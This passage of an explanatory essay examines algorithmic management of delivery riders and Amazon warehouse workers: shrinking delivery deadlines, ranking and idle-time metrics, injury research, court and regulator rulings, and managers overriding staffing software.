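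The software's task was also difficult. Flex drivers delivered about 95% of parcels on time and without problems, according to one of Bloomberg's sources, and the algorithms searched the other 5% for patterns. That is an average of two problems in a block of 40 parcels, so some problems are normal. If one driver delivers to houses and has one problem per block, while another delivers to apartment complexes at 5 a.m. and has four, their totals after ten blocks are 10 and 40. That is clearly a pattern, but the gates at the apartment complexes may explain it. Amazon could check by comparing the second driver with others who delivered to the same buildings at the same hour.

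Former employees said the engineers had worked hard to allow for traffic and trouble getting into apartments. Early on, the system gave drivers too little time to reach the station, a serious mistake that Amazon corrected after ratings fell for drivers generally. Average ratings reveal a mistake that affects everybody, but they barely change when it affects only the few drivers who deliver to one apartment complex, so those drivers depend on somebody reading their appeals.

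Sources disagree about why Amazon didn't put more people on appeals. Vertesi and Enriquez see drivers' inability to contest penalties more as a sign that a layer of managers is missing than as deliberate harshness. Former Amazon managers told Bloomberg that the company expected mistakes and bad headlines but considered it cheaper to trust the algorithms than to pay people to investigate, as long as drivers were easy to replace. Vertesi and Enriquez acknowledge that they could not see how platforms' designers made decisions, so the managers' account deserves more weight on this question, though former managers can have grievances.

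Amazon called the drivers' complaints anecdotal and said they didn't represent the experience of the vast majority of drivers. It also said it had invested heavily in showing drivers their standing and that it investigated all appeals. Bloomberg spoke to 15 drivers, four of whom said Amazon had wrongly terminated them. That sample is too small to estimate how often the system made mistakes. If Amazon did investigate the two appeals, it still didn't answer either driver's main point.

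Amazon may handle appeals better now than it did six years ago, when these events happened, though its current policy and guidance give no particular reason to think so. Drivers can check in the app which areas are lowering their standing, which should help them notice an error early. But neither document explains how to get a late delivery excused, how long an appeal takes or who decides it.

### Deadlines that shorten as riders speed up

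A Flex driver can spread a delay over several hours, but a rider with a hot meal has perhaps half an hour. Food delivery deadlines may also get shorter as riders go faster.

This can happen without anyone intending it. The platform predicts how long a delivery will take from records of past deliveries, adds a margin, and uses the result as the deadline. Riders hurry to beat the deadline because lateness costs them money. Their faster trips enter the records, and the next prediction comes out shorter. If riders finish on average in a share f of the time allowed, and the platform multiplies the average trip by k to set the new deadline, then

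new deadline = k × f × old deadline

The deadline shrinks whenever k × f is less than 1. Suppose riders take 85% of the time allowed and the platform adds a margin of 10%. Then k × f = 1.1 × 0.85 = 0.935, and each update cuts the deadline by 6.5%:

| Update | Deadline (minutes) | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0 | 34.0 |
| 1 | 37.4 | 31.8 |
| 2 | 35.0 | 29.7 |
| 3 | 32.7 | 27.8 |
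| 4 | 30.6 | 26.0 |

If a rider who stops at every red light needs 32 minutes, the fourth update is the first to allow too little time. From then on, the rider has to break the law or be late. The figures are invented, and a real system would use many more inputs. The time allowed would also stop shrinking once riders could go no faster, but they would have stopped riding safely well before then.

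No single rider can do much about this. A rider who slows down adds one slow trip to many thousands of fast ones, which hardly changes the next prediction, and gets a late delivery on their record. If all the riders in a city slowed down together, the predicted times would lengthen and everyone would benefit. Slowing down is an override that mostly benefits other riders, much like the courier's decision to slow down outside a school.

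The Chinese magazine Renwu brought this problem to wide attention in September 2020 with an investigation of the country's two main food delivery platforms, Meituan and Ele.me. It reported that the maximum time for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018. Riders described running red lights and riding against traffic to keep up. Ping Sun, a researcher who had studied them for years, told the magazine that riders who broke traffic rules to save time were also supplying data that led to shorter deadlines.

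Some of the fall in delivery times may have been harmless, since better routing or faster cooking at restaurants would also shorten them. The investigation cited police figures from Shanghai, where an accident killed or injured a delivery rider every two and a half days in the first half of 2017. Without the number of riders and the distance they covered, that rate can't show how much of the danger came from the deadlines. The riders' own accounts are better evidence of the deadlines' effect because they explain why the riders took risks.

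### What the Chinese platforms changed

Both companies responded within days. Ele.me announced a button that let customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer. This left the decision to customers, who couldn't see the road and had no particular reason to think about it, and many people in China objected that the company was passing its responsibility to them. Meituan promised riders eight minutes of flexibility, which would help any rider running slightly late, whether or not the customer agreed to wait.

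If the platform keeps basing its predictions on ever faster trips, the deadline will still shrink, and an extra eight minutes would only delay the point at which the law-abiding rider in the example above runs out of time. In July 2021, Chinese regulators addressed the prediction itself by telling platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" to assess riders, and to relax delivery times where appropriate. Meituan then said it calculated several estimates for each order, one from its prediction model and others designed as safeguards, and used the longest. This keeps the deadline from falling below the safeguard estimates, which helps provided that they don't also come from records of people speeding.

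China's internet regulator addressed delivery algorithms again in a campaign in late 2024, and Meituan said in 2025 that it would phase out fines for late deliveries by the end of that year. Trials replaced fines with points that riders lose for lateness but can earn back, so being late once hurts them less than it would under fines. But if points affect bonuses or access to orders, riders are still penalized for lateness, just as Uber drivers are penalized for falling out of a higher tier.

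Indian companies have defended much shorter delivery times by arguing that the speed doesn't come from riders. Quick-commerce services such as Blinkit deliver groceries from small local warehouses and have advertised ten-minute delivery. When the food delivery company Zomato, which later bought Blinkit, announced a ten-minute service in 2022, its founder Deepinder Goyal said that riders wouldn't know the promised time and wouldn't be penalized for missing it. The speed was supposed to come from short distances and fast packing.

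If a company keeps to this, slowing down for a junction has no effect on the rider's record, and the rider loses little by using the override. Riders paid per order still lose some income, because they can fit in more orders by going faster. Blinkit dropped the ten-minute slogan in January 2026, after pressure from India's labour minister. That may make customers more patient, but it doesn't change the pay per order.

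### Rankings that ignore the reason

Deliveroo's riders in Italy had to protect their record for reliability before they started work. The company ranked them by how often they missed a booked session or cancelled one with less than 24 hours' notice, and by how often they worked at the busiest times. The highest-ranked riders could book the coming week's sessions from 11 a.m. on Monday, while others had to wait until 3 p.m. or 5 p.m., when many of the good sessions had gone.

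Three Italian unions challenged the ranking, and on December 31, 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that it was indirectly discriminatory. A late cancellation lowered a rider's reliability score by the same amount whether the rider was ill, on strike or just didn't feel like working. The court found that this put riders who wanted to strike at a particular disadvantage. It ordered Deliveroo, which had already stopped using the ranking, to pay €50,000 in damages.

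The court noticed that Deliveroo made exceptions, for instance when its own platform had malfunctioned. The company could therefore consider reasons when it chose to, and had decided that a fault in its app excused a missed session but a fever did not. This weakens a common defence of automated scoring, that the software can't know why someone departed from the plan. Riders could often explain why if the company asked, and it would then only have to decide which reasons to accept.

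If the company accepted reasons for late cancellations, some riders would invent an illness to keep their ranking, and checking each claim would take staff time. Other employers handle the same problem tolerably well, for example by asking for a doctor's note after a few days. A platform could also excuse a small number of late cancellations without asking for evidence, which would cover most genuine illnesses and limit how much anyone could gain by lying.

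In 2021, Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million. The authority found that, among other failings, Foodinho had not properly explained its scoring system to riders, lacked adequate checks that the results were accurate and fair, and gave riders no proper way to have a person review an automated decision. A poor score could reduce a rider's access to work, so riders had a strong interest in being able to contest it.

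The authority opened a second investigation after Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old rider, was fatally injured in a road accident in Florence in October 2022 while making a delivery for Glovo. Soon afterwards, the company sent an automated message saying it had deactivated his account for failing to comply with the terms and conditions. In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho another €5 million and found that the company was still making automated decisions about riders without giving them an adequate way to get human review.

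## Work rates and idle-time tracking in warehouses

Amazon's warehouse workers have supervisors on the same floor, so unlike Flex drivers, they can explain a delay to someone who can see its cause. But their overrides are much smaller. A driver avoiding a dangerous road makes one decision that adds ten minutes, while a picker who wants to lift safely may have to make the same decision hundreds of times a shift, each time adding a few seconds that the scanner records.

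Much of the public evidence on how Amazon sets this pace comes from *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee (HELP), then chaired by Bernie Sanders. Over 18 months, the staff heard from nearly 500 workers, interviewed 135, and collected more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from them. Amazon gave the committee staff a briefing, tours of two warehouses, 26 letters and 285 documents, but no emails. Nearly half of the documents were training materials for first-aid staff. Because the workers volunteered, their accounts, like drivers' forum posts, are better evidence of what the rules are than of how many people the rules harm.

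### Items per hour and seconds per item

The most familiar metric is units per hour, which Amazon calls the rate. Workers in warehouses with robots told the committee that Amazon expected them to stow as many as 350 items an hour or pick as many as 450. On a machine that seals small packages, the expected rate was 600 an hour, or one every six seconds. Over a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks, that comes to 5,400 packages.

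Amazon denies having fixed quotas and has called its figures "target performance expectations". The targets vary with the building, the season and the job, so "fixed" may be the wrong word. But one worker photographed a whiteboard that listed 250 small boxes an hour as the expected rate, and the distinction is little help to a worker who falls short of it.

Amazon also measures takt time, a manufacturing term that it uses for the average number of seconds between scans. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less over the whole shift, including any time spent stretching, using the toilet or dealing with a faulty machine. At that rate, a worker handles 277 items an hour. A worker who waits three minutes for help with a heavy box loses the time for 14 items, and has to average about 12.3 seconds an item for the rest of the hour to stay on target.

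A stower can make up lost time once, but this gets harder if the safe method takes longer every time, as when the upper shelves can only be reached with a step stool. Suppose a stower takes 13.5 seconds an item, one item in ten goes on a high shelf, and using the stool adds ten seconds. The average rises to 14.5 seconds, and the rate falls from 267 items an hour to 248.

### When a pause becomes idle time

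The third metric records when a worker is not scanning. Amazon has changed its rules for this metric several times. The table combines the committee's evidence with cases from Reuters' *Behind Amazon’s 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022).

| Date | Rule or incident |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | A worker in Carteret, New Jersey, gets a reprimand for six minutes off task, during the same shift |
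| November 2020 | Amazon tells members of Congress that time off task accrues after five unplanned minutes between scans |
| June 2021 | Amazon says it now averages time off task over a longer period, without specifying how long |
| December 2023 | A worker in DuPont, Washington, gets a written warning for 34 minutes of "unknown idle time" |
| April–June 2024 | Amazon defines time off task as more than one hour of unknown idle time in a shift |

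The 2024 rules are more lenient than the 2020 rules in that a single six-minute gap should no longer lead to a reprimand. But the one-hour threshold in the latest definition only determines when Amazon calls the time "time off task", and the worker in DuPont received a warning for roughly half an hour. Under the 2024 rules, unknown idle time can start to count after 30 cumulative minutes away from the workstation software without a valid reason. One worker told the committee that 30 minutes in a ten-hour shift was enough for a written warning at her warehouse.

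The DuPont worker had accumulated 48 minutes of idle time and explained that it came from several trips to the toilet. The manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back in a building of a million square feet, and counted the other 34. A worker's explanation can matter here, as it often did not for a delivery driver, but the worker has to remember what happened, and managers sometimes raised idle time days or weeks later. One worker timed everything on a watch and another kept a notebook.

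Thirty minutes is a reasonable allowance if it only has to cover a few short rests, but one worker listed a long walk to the toilet, conveyor breakdowns and a manager stopping to chat as sources of her time off task. A worker who has lost 25 minutes this way by the afternoon has only five left for helping a colleague.

### From a slow week to dismissal

Amazon compares each worker's weekly performance with that of others doing the same job in the same building, and the slowest 5% may face discipline. Repeated warnings can lead to dismissal. The system covers entry-level workers at fulfilment centres (where staff store, pick and pack orders) who have worked at least 160 hours in total and at least five hours in the relevant job that week. Amazon told the committee that it dismisses very few people this way.

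Ranking workers against each other makes it riskier to slow down alone than together. In a hypothetical group of 100 stowers with rates spread evenly from 250 to 299 items an hour, a stower who handles 267 has 34 slower colleagues. If she alone starts using the step stool, her rate falls to 248 and she comes last. If everybody uses it and slows by about the same proportion, the order stays the same and she is as safe as before. The delivery riders were in a similar position, because their deadlines would have lengthened if they had all slowed down together.

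In 2020, however, a worker in the slowest 5% received an automatic write-up only if their rate was also half the expected rate or less. Under that condition, none of the 100 stowers would get one, and they could use the step stool without risking a write-up. The committee could not determine whether the condition still applies. If it does, the formal penalty for working carefully may be much smaller than workers believe, and Amazon could considerably reduce the pressure by telling them so.

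Fear of discipline is understandable given how many notices Amazon has issued. In the year to April 2020, according to court papers obtained by Reuters, a warehouse on Staten Island in New York issued more than 13,000 "disciplines", which include warnings, suspensions and dismissals. It had about 5,300 employees, so it issued around two and a half per job. A warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, issued more than 15,000 with about 4,200 workers, and one in North Haven, Connecticut, issued more than 5,000 with about 4,800. Because of staff turnover, more people worked in each building than these headcounts suggest, so the number per person was lower. Still, the rate in Robbinsville was more than three times that in North Haven, so a worker's chance of getting a notice seems to have depended heavily on the building.

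The totals do not show how many notices were about speed. Amazon told Reuters in 2022 that less than a quarter of its feedback to workers was about things to improve, and that most of that portion was about attendance. An internal chart that the committee obtained, covering January 2019 to mid-2020, shows speed as by far the most common reason for a write-up. Both could be true if Amazon's practice had changed by 2022 or if it was counting different kinds of feedback. Amazon also said that the individual notices Reuters described did not reflect its current policies, and that some managers had wrongly disciplined workers they should have coached.

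One of those notices went to Gerald Bryson, who counted stock on Staten Island. In 2018, after a written warning about mistakes, he slowed down to get the count right. Amazon then faulted him for counting 295 items an hour when it expected 478. He sped up to 371, got two more write-ups that month, and later received others for errors. In January 2019 he counted nearly 8,000 items over four days and received a note of praise, but by then his feet were swollen and his body ached. Slowing down enough to avoid notices for errors got Bryson written up for slowness, even though penalizing errors should in principle protect careful work.

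### What it costs to work safely

Amazon's safety rules require many of the actions that its speed metrics discourage. The company tells workers to use a stool for high shelves, to lift items of 50 to 100 pounds in pairs, and to keep three points of contact on a ladder. A worker who follows these rules is therefore obeying one instruction from Amazon and overriding another. The metrics register each choice differently:

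| Safer choice | How it appears in the metrics |
|---|---|
| Using a step stool | Longer takt time, lower rate |
| Waiting for help with a heavy item | Lower rate, possibly idle time |
| Leaving a station to help a colleague | Lower rate and possibly idle time for the helper |
| Resting a sore arm | Longer takt time, then idle time |
| Stopping an overloaded conveyor | Fewer items for everybody on the line |
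| Reporting a fault and waiting for repairs | Longer takt time, and idle time unless a manager excuses it |

Lifting in pairs is the hardest of these to do, because two people have to lose time. The person with the heavy box avoids an injury, but the helper gains only the colleague's goodwill, and several workers told the committee that there was often nobody available. One woman who asked for help with a 90-pound item stuck in a conveyor was told that the warehouse didn't "do team lifts" and that she should hurry because she was behind. She lifted it alone and suffered three bulging discs and four dislocated ribs.

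One person can stop the conveyor quickly, but everyone notices. Workers described managers shouting to find out who had pressed the button. Unlike the penalty for missing a target, this one is immediate and public, and it probably deters people from stopping the conveyor even where no written rule does.

Amazon could keep measuring speed without putting workers who use the safe method at such a disadvantage. If a tenth of the items need a stool, the target rate could allow for the extra ten seconds, much as Alibaba changed its packing instructions when it learned which boxes its packers would avoid. Amazon could also record a two-person lift as productive time for both workers.

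### Amazon's own research on speed and injury

In 2023, Amazon recorded 6.54 injuries for every 100 full-time warehouse workers, compared with 4.8 across all American warehouses. Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have at least 1,000 employees, where the rate was 5.4. But it runs 168 of the 255 warehouses of that size and employs nearly 80% of their workers, so that rate largely reflects Amazon's own injuries. The company also points out that its rate has fallen since 2019, when it was 9.01. That is a 27% drop, but the committee objects that 2019 was an unusually bad year. Measured from 2017, the drop is about 10%.

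Amazon's warehouses may differ from other firms' in layout, goods, staff turnover and how thoroughly they record injuries, so the gap in injury rates doesn't show that speed is responsible. Amazon's internal research is more informative because it compares workers and periods within the company.

The largest study, Project Soteria, began in 2020 after injuries fell to 40% below their 2019 level early in the pandemic. Amazon had stopped monitoring rates in early March, paused discipline for slowness about two weeks later, and given workers unlimited unpaid time off until May. The researchers analysed 42 variables for about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks to find out why injuries had fallen. They concluded that pausing the discipline had contributed. In some buildings, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for speed, an increase they attributed to stress and fear of dismissal.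 They also estimated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%.

Soteria and another project, Elderwand, led to several proposals:

| Proposal | Evidence behind it | What Amazon did |
|---|---|---|
| Keep discipline for slowness paused (2020) | Injuries fell during the pause | Declined |
| Test more flexible time off (2020) | Lower injury risk among workers who had it | Declined |
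| Write up the slowest 3% instead of 5% (2020) | Higher injury risk after write-ups | Adopted it in October 2020, later returned to 5% |
| Limit repetitions in picking (Elderwand, 2021) | An estimate of the number at which back injuries become more likely | Declined after testing the effect on customers |
| Rotate pickers into other jobs for at least a quarter of the shift (2021) | Muscle and joint injuries halved in a pilot at one warehouse | Has announced some job rotation, but showed the committee no link to the pilot |
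| Wait 10–15 seconds before robots bring the next shelves (2022) | More injuries at higher rates in warehouses with robots | Declined after a second team reviewed the findings |

According to a Soteria document from August 2020, leaders wanted ways to reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity" or on-time delivery. The team then estimated that pickers could go from 282 items an hour to as many as 341 without raising injuries, but only with seven other changes, including full staffing and more than six times as much extra unpaid time off. The committee found no evidence that Amazon tried this.

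The rotation pilot suggests that safety and speed may conflict less than the leaders feared. The average picking rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, but by the end it was above 300. The pilot covered one building for about three months, and other things may have changed there at the same time, but it would have been inexpensive to repeat.

### Amazon's answer and the causal claim

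Amazon told the committee that Soteria's methods were flawed and that a later review by its Core AI team had refuted the findings. Core AI, a group of economists, engineers and scientists, found no statistically significant causal effect of speed on injury. Workers who handled 250 items an hour had almost half the injury rate of those who handled 100. The team suggested that slower workers might have more "frailty", meaning a greater underlying likelihood of injury.

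Core AI itself acknowledged a simpler explanation, that people who are already in pain work more slowly. Its data did not let the team follow a worker from one day to the next, so someone who hurt a shoulder on Monday and reported it on Tuesday, after a slow morning, would appear as a slow worker with an injury. The team also had no data on expected rates. It therefore could not distinguish a worker who comfortably handles 150 items an hour from one who reaches 150 while rushing towards a target of 300, although only the second is under the kind of pressure that might discourage an override.

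Soteria's finding on write-ups has a similar weakness. Amazon writes up slow workers, and if some are slow because they are already hurt, injuries would be more common after write-ups even if the write-ups did no harm. The fall in injuries during the pandemic is also hard to interpret because much else changed that spring. A third internal analysis, from 2022, found a strong correlation between productivity and injury in one type of warehouse with robots, but little or none in several other types. An Amazon witness criticised the analysis for leaving out factors such as workers' time in the job.

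Washington State cited Amazon four times in 2021 and 2022 over unsafe work, but the agency that heard Amazon's appeal overturned the citations in 2024. The state said it planned to challenge the ruling.

Even so, the pace probably causes some of the injuries, at least where workers repeat the same movement for most of a shift. Amazon's own ergonomics policy rates muscle and joint disorders as "very likely" under those conditions. It is much less certain how many injuries a slower pace would prevent. Amazon could find out by having its robots wait a few seconds longer at randomly chosen workstations and, after a year, comparing injuries there with those at the other workstations.

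There is less evidence on how often workers see a safer course and don't take it. Muscle and joint disorders made up 57% of Amazon's recorded injuries in 2023, and many of these build up over thousands of movements. One worker with lasting neck pain turned his head 1,600 to 2,000 times a day. He probably couldn't have prevented the injury by overriding the software at any single moment; he needed a slower job. The woman with the 90-pound item, by contrast, knew what the safer course was and asked for it. The committee collected many accounts of workers skipping the stool or lifting alone to keep up, but these accounts don't show how often this happens.

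Amazon could get a better figure without much difficulty. It knows which items are heavy, so it could have observers record how many of them two people lift together. It could then stop counting the time against either worker and see whether the number rises. The size of any increase would show how many safe lifts the metrics had been preventing.

### The French case against short-gap tracking

In France, the argument was over whether Amazon could collect such detailed records at all. The country's data protection regulator, the CNIL, inspected two Amazon warehouses in 2019 and fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million in December 2023. Its summary, published on the European Data Protection Board's website as the EDPB's *Employee monitoring* (2024), objects to three indicators:

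- "Stow machine gun" flagged an item that a worker scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.
- "Idle time" flagged a scanner that had been inactive for ten minutes or more.
- "Latency under ten minutes" flagged gaps of between one and ten minutes, which Amazon tracked around breaks and at the start and end of shifts.

The first indicator is unusual because it flags workers for going too fast. Amazon said that such quick scans tended to mean a storage error or a safety risk. But the indicator would do little to protect a worker's normal pace, since even someone stowing 350 items an hour spends about ten seconds on each.

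The regulator accepted that Amazon had legitimate reasons to monitor its stock and its workers, but considered this level of detail excessive. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, the regulator objected that workers had to be ready to justify even short interruptions, and argued that weekly totals would serve Amazon's purposes. Amazon said that idle time could mean a technical fault, a worker who needed support or an unauthorised break, but the scanner recorded all three in the same way.

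Measuring work rates by weekly totals would make it easier for a worker to pause. Ten minutes is 17% of an hour but only about 0.5% of a 35-hour week, so stopping once to deal with a hazard would barely affect the weekly figure. Weekly totals would not protect a worker who used the slower, safer method all week.

On December 23, 2025, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, reversed the central part of the decision. According to ACA-Europe's bulletin of court rulings, *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), the court held that the indicators served legitimate interests without intruding excessively on workers' privacy, health or safety. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports that the court found the fast-scan alert didn't force anyone to work at a particular speed, the idle alert ignored short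 pauses, and the third indicator covered only the minutes around breaks. But Amazon had failed to justify keeping every indicator for 31 days, so the court cut the fine to €15 million instead of cancelling it.

During the CNIL's investigation, Amazon offered to keep the data for seven days. It also said it would switch off the fast-scan alert and raise the idle threshold from ten minutes to 30, Silicon UK reported. The ruling removes the legal objection that prompted the last two changes. Even under the ten-minute threshold, a French worker can wait three minutes mid-shift for help with a heavy box without setting off the idle alert. But the wait still lowers the number of items the worker handles that hour, and the court allowed Amazon to keep measuring that number.

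## Managers and appeal reviewers who are measured too

An Amazon warehouse worker who loses 20 minutes to a jammed conveyor can explain this to a manager, who can remove the time from the worker's record. That makes the manager the main safeguard against a mistaken penalty. But the manager is also measured on output and has to listen to the explanation while running a shift.

### Who has to act before a dismissal

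In September 2018, a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that investigates unfair labour practices, about a worker who had complained about his dismissal. *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019) reported that the letter described a system that generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity "without input from supervisors". *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers* (CBS News) reported that Amazon had fired around 300 full-time workers at its Baltimore warehouse for inefficiency in about a year, roughly 10% of the staff there.

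According to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, Amazon said that its lawyer had made a mistake and that no automatic system dismissed anyone. But Amazon described the supervisor's role in two ways. In one statement, it said supervisors could override the process. In the other, reported by Bort (2019) in *Amazon’s warehouse-worker tracking system can automatically pick people to fire*, it said the software prepared the paperwork but a supervisor had to agree to each dismissal.

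Whether a supervisor must approve a dismissal or can only override it matters when supervisors are busy. Suppose the software prepares a dismissal on Friday and nobody has time to look at it. The worker loses the job by default if supervisors can only override the software, but still has it on Monday if a supervisor has to agree. Even when agreement is required, signing takes a few seconds, while refusing probably takes an explanation.

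Three hundred dismissals in a year is about six a week, so managers in Baltimore should have had time to consider each one properly. There would have been more warnings than dismissals, and KUOW reports that managers could stop a warning if the worker's answer satisfied them. Amazon's published replies don't say how many warnings or dismissals supervisors stopped. Those figures would have been better evidence of human control than its denial.

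### The longest idle time on the shift

Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* (2023), which its Staten Island warehouse was using in 2019, required each manager to "identify and engage the top offender" on every shift, meaning the worker with the most time off task. The manager was then supposed to hold a "seek to understand" conversation with that worker and deduct any time lost to "true barriers", such as a tracking fault.

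Vice's *Internal Documents Show Amazon's Dystopian System for Tracking Workers* (2022) reports that managers were trained to write up the top offender. Amazon's guidelines are milder. They required a manager to question somebody every shift, but the manager could issue a written warning only if at least 30 minutes remained after the deductions, and only after consulting human resources. The stated goal was to make workers aware of the checks, "not where we are writing everyone up".

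Somebody always has the most idle time, even on a shift where everyone has worked well. If the manager accepted that worker's explanation, the guidelines allowed the manager to move on to the next worker on the list, which could mean a second conversation. Rejecting the explanation also took work, because the manager had to complete a template, get approval and deliver the warning by the end of the worker's next shift. A manager in a hurry might have found it easiest to excuse enough minutes to bring the total under 30 and not move on to the next worker.

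A sample record from March 2019, which Vice describes, shows how much could depend on one of these judgements:

| Scanner inactive | Minutes | Worker's explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:22–18:37 | 15 | Went to one floor and was sent to another | Counted |
| 20:00–20:05 | 5 | Equipment problem, which a colleague confirmed | Excused |
| 20:30–20:40 | 10 | In the toilet | Excused |
| 21:13–21:23 | 10 | Talking to another worker | Counted |
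| 23:04–23:15 | 11 | Does not remember | Counted |

The counted gaps add up to 36 minutes, enough for a first written warning. If the manager had also excused the trip to the wrong floor, the total would have been 21 minutes and the worker would have received no warning. The scanner record would look the same whether the worker made a mistake or followed a bad instruction.

In a more serious case from the same warehouse, the system recorded three hours and 57 minutes of inactivity in one day. The worker could account for an hour and 12 minutes of it, and Amazon dismissed them over the rest. The review had a real effect, since it removed 30% of the recorded time. But the worker had to explain each gap, and any they couldn't explain counted against them.

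Workers with at least 90 days' service could appeal certain penalties to either the site's leader or a panel made up mostly of ordinary workers. The panel looks like the better choice for anyone with a good excuse, because its members know how often scanners fail and most of them aren't responsible for the warehouse's output. Workers from temporary agencies could not appeal at all.

### When the tracking data are wrong

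Workers at other Amazon warehouses describe managers' decisions about the record as unpredictable. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on two years of ethnographic research, including observation of three online communities of Amazon workers and interviews with 16 people from 16 warehouses in 12 American states. Nearly all the interviewees said the tracking system often failed to reflect what they had done. Scanners logged people out while they walked to an item, and work missed because a conveyor broke down could appear in the worker's figures.

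To correct an error, a worker had to persuade a manager. One interviewee used the phrase "bridging dead time" for explaining what had happened between two scans. Another said that managers sometimes believed the explanation and sometimes gave a verbal warning for something that wasn't the worker's fault. The system once recorded a third as on a break for an hour while she was working. Her managers accepted that the record was wrong, and she felt lucky to get on well with them.

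If a correction depends on a good relationship, a shy or new worker has less protection than a popular one with the same faulty scanner. A manager's existing suspicions matter too. Reuters describes a dock worker in North Haven, Connecticut, whose manager confronted him for leaving his post and doubted his explanation that he had gone to get a tool. The worker swore, and the manager emailed human resources three times encouraging the company to discipline him for swearing. It eventually did. The dispute had shifted from whether he needed the tool to the language he used.

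The data also contain errors in workers' favour, and nobody has a reason to report those. Some of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees printed barcodes and scanned them in one place instead of walking between shelves. One scanned the same book and shelf ten times, then put away all ten copies together. Two friends at neighbouring stations would scan an item for each other when one stepped away briefly. A manager who sees a difference between two workers may therefore be seeing only that one is better at hiding idle time.

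Managers can edit the records for their own benefit too. One interviewee explained that they "hide hours in the system" to avoid a poor figure for throughput per hour, the volume of work divided by the hours staff spend on it. If 50 people work ten hours each and handle 12,000 packages, throughput is 24 packages an hour. A manager who records 50 of those 500 hours under another activity raises the figure to 26.7, although the number of packages handled is the same.

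Cheon and Erickson's interviews show that the people who judge workers' numbers are often judged on numbers too. One worker who had helped to run a picking team said that she had to stop thinking of everyone as a person, because she was "just trying to calculate" the rate she could reach that day. None of the interviewees was a manager, so the interviews show what workers believed about managers' motives but can't confirm it. Cheon and Erickson also don't describe a manager who protected a throughput figure by refusing to correct an error.

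Amazon seems to have recognised part of the problem. Maju Kuruvilla, a former Amazon engineering executive, told BloombergQuint that the company had noticed some managers becoming little more than "faces behind laptops". He had worked on automation tools intended partly to get managers talking to workers again. A manager who regularly walks the floor would at least know the conveyor had broken down before the worker had to prove it.

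### The staffing software that managers switched off

In 2026 software put similar pressure on Amazon's managers by directing their own decisions. The tool, Full Facility Load Balancing, checks staffing about every three minutes and recommends moving workers from overstaffed areas to busier ones. Internal projections put the savings at nearly seven million hours of labour and $193 million a year, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). Amazon called those figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

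Business Insider, which obtained planning documents and Slack messages, reported in July that some Amazon managers were ignoring the software's recommendations, finding ways around them or asking engineers to turn off the controls that enforced them. *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, retells the report in detail. Soon after Amazon first tested the controls, one manager asked for them to be turned off immediately and promised to explain later. A product manager suspended them within minutes.

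The managers complained that the software recommended cutting staff after a brief dip in packages, even though the work was about to pick up again. They said it also took people away from urgent areas and stopped managers from giving idle workers something to do, and that some workers couldn't receive a new task while different systems synchronised. One manager said the staffing changes left packages circulating around the building instead of going through the first time.

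Another manager asked whether the software understood that "6 foot three Henry" would be much better at chasing late work than Henrietta, a small woman of 67. The manager may have known how well each of them did the job, which would be a good reason to override the software. But an employer that assigned work by age and size alone could discriminate against Henrietta, so an override can introduce a manager's prejudices as well as knowledge the software lacks.

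Amazon's planners concluded that the software's recommendations were necessary but not enough, because manual changes and old habits would undermine even the best model. They also argued that Amazon could not measure the software's accuracy without enforcement. The company began to track managers' changes more closely and planned to limit how far they could depart from the recommendations. "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026," according to a planning document quoted by Shopifreaks. One of the company's measures of success for that year was a fall in manual interventions.

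Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of its report was incorrect. It said it was testing the tools at a small number of American sites, where managers still made the final staffing decisions and the software only gave them better information. It said the quotations came from an early planning document and the messages were feedback from a handful of managers, collected so that engineers could fix problems. Because pilots are meant to bring out complaints, the messages are weak evidence of how well the software works now. They are stronger evidence that some managers had reasons to override it and, at that time, could still get somebody to turn it off.

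A falling number of interventions is as ambiguous as a low override rate, because it can mean that the recommendations have improved or that managers can no longer override them. Suppose managers override 100 recommendations a week, 60 of them rightly. If engineers fix 40 of the 60 bad recommendations and the managers otherwise behave as before, overrides fall from 100 to 60. If Amazon locks the controls instead, overrides fall to zero, which counts as a larger improvement by this measure even though the warehouse carries out all 60 bad recommendations.

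The planners had a point about accuracy, because when a manager rejects a recommendation, nobody finds out what would have happened if the workers had moved. Amazon could find out by enforcing a random selection of recommendations, rather than all of them, and comparing the results, as Zalando did with its managers' discounts. Amazon would need to make an exception for emergencies and count the packages that went round twice as well as the hours saved.

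Reports on the planning documents describe a target for the project but no penalty for individual managers, so it is unclear whether overriding the software could hurt anyone's career. Managers are still responsible for their areas' results, and one who follows a recommendation and then misses a deadline may have to explain why. Keeping extra people would probably let the manager meet it. Managers would be in an awkward position if Amazon enforced the recommendations, limiting their control over staffing, but still judged them on output.

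### Overrides that protect a manager's figures

Some of the overrides were probably bad for the warehouse. IT之家 reports that managers wanted to keep more people in their own areas to maintain productivity there, and that Amazon's documents described overstaffing, "hidden hours" and the use of loopholes. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* also mentions loopholes that managers used to add staff hours.

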